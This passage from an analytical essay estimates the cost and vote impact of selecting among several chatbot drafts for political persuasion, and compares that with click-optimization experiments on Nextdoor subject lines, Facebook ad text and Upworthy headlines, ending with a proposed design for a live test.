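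Under the original assumptions, selection would lower the $74 figure to about $70 if it made conversations 6% more persuasive, or to about $56 if it made them a third more persuasive. But if each of the twelve drafts cost as much as an ordinary reply, the eleven extra drafts would add 55 cents per conversation, or 15%, before the cost of scoring. That would be worth paying for the gain on the Llama models but not for the gain on the commercial ones. Cheaper models would change this calculation, as would generating all twelve drafts from a single reading of the conversation.

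The number of people who accept the invitation matters more than how persuasive the conversations are. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering payment, 73 (0.88%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the ad to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Making those conversations 6% more persuasive would add about 3,500 votes, and so would raising the response rate from 0.88% to 0.94%. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that research on digital persuasion has paid too little attention to how many people messages reach. A campaign might therefore gain more by using selection on its invitations than on its arguments.

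### Live tests of messages optimized for clicks

Companies already optimize short messages this way and measure success by clicks. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Let AI Entertain You*, tested email subject lines at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a model that writes ads. Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, used old data from the news site Upworthy to simulate choosing headlines.

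| Test | Selection or training | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nextdoor, live | None: ChatGPT wrote the subject line | First words of the post | 2.8% fewer visits |
| Nextdoor, live | Selection: a scorer chose between ChatGPT's line and the post's first words | First words of the post | 1% more visits |
| Facebook, live | Training: the writing model learned from click data | Model trained to imitate good ads | 6.7% higher click rate |
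| Upworthy, simulated | Selection: a model chose among human-written headlines | Random choice | Found the best headline 46.9% of the time, against 33% |

The Nextdoor experiment is the closest of these to a live test of selection, because it measured the same writing model with and without a scorer. The scorer turned a 2.8% loss into a 1% gain, but Nextdoor could have eliminated the loss without any ranking, by never using ChatGPT's subject lines. Only the 1% gain had to come from choosing the better line for each post.

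Zeng and colleagues also tried choosing among more ChatGPT drafts. The best of five scored 42% higher on average than a single draft, but engagement did not clearly improve in the live test. This could be the winner's curse, although they suspect random noise from a technical difference in how they ran the test. They don't report confidence intervals, so it is hard to judge how reliable any of the Nextdoor results are.

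The Facebook trial ran for ten weeks in early 2024 with about 35,000 advertisers. Jiang and colleagues trained a reward model on past ads that differed only in their text, then used it to train the ad-writing model by reinforcement learning. The click rate rose from about 3.1% to 3.3%, and the interval for the relative increase was roughly 1% to 13%.

The trial does not show what selection with the same reward model would have achieved. In both groups, advertisers picked which versions to use, and Facebook tended to show the ones that performed best. Advertisers who had the click-trained model created 18.5% more versions, which gave Facebook more to choose from, so some of the gain may have come from this selection.

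A reward model trained to predict each ad's click rate was worse at ranking similar texts than one trained on pairs of ads to predict which did better. The UK persuasion scorer predicted how much each conversation would change someone's opinion. Training it on pairs might have made it better at choosing among similar replies, but people in a live conversation see only one reply at each point, so there are no natural pairs.

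The Upworthy study shows that messages written for the same occasion are hard to rank. Its data came from 17,681 headline tests between 2013 and 2015. GPT-4, prompted to pick the catchiest headline, was right at most 40% of the time, while a small Llama model fine-tuned on earlier tests was right 46.9% of the time. This supports scoring messages with a trained model rather than a prompted one, although even the trained model was wrong more than half the time.

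Ye and colleagues got the best results by combining predictions with live testing. Their method starts with the headlines with the highest predicted click rates, then sends more readers to whichever ones attract clicks. With many readers, this got 4% to 5% more clicks in the simulation than using the predictions alone. A campaign could do the same with an invitation that thousands of people will see, but not with a chatbot's reply to one person.

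### Why a click is not a changed belief

People click on a headline or subject line before reading the argument, and may do so because they are curious, angry, or want to see what the other side is saying. A subject line that states the main fact could inform more people but attract fewer clicks, because readers would not need to open the email. In advertising, Jiang and colleagues also use clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to measure as precisely.

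Optimizing for clicks can also change the writing in ways that may not help persuasion. *From What Works to Why It Works*, a seminar abstract from the business school CEIBS, reports that fine-tuning a model on headline tests raised the share of its headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. Readers who click may trust the article less once they see that the story isn't shocking.

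Clicks matter because people have to start a conversation before it can persuade them. But the extra people that a better invitation brings in may already be supporters, or may leave after one message, so the campaign would have to measure opinions as well as clicks.

A live test of selection for persuasion should therefore randomize people after they have started talking to the chatbot. If researchers randomized everyone who saw an invitation and only 0.88% talked to the chatbot, a gain of 0.63 points among those who talked would be less than 0.006 points averaged over everyone. Detecting that would take more than 100 million people per group, compared with roughly 9,000 if only people already in conversation were randomized. At $3.68 per conversation, recruiting two groups of 9,000 and running the chatbot without selection would cost about $66,000. The extra drafts, the scorer and a follow-up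 survey would add to that.
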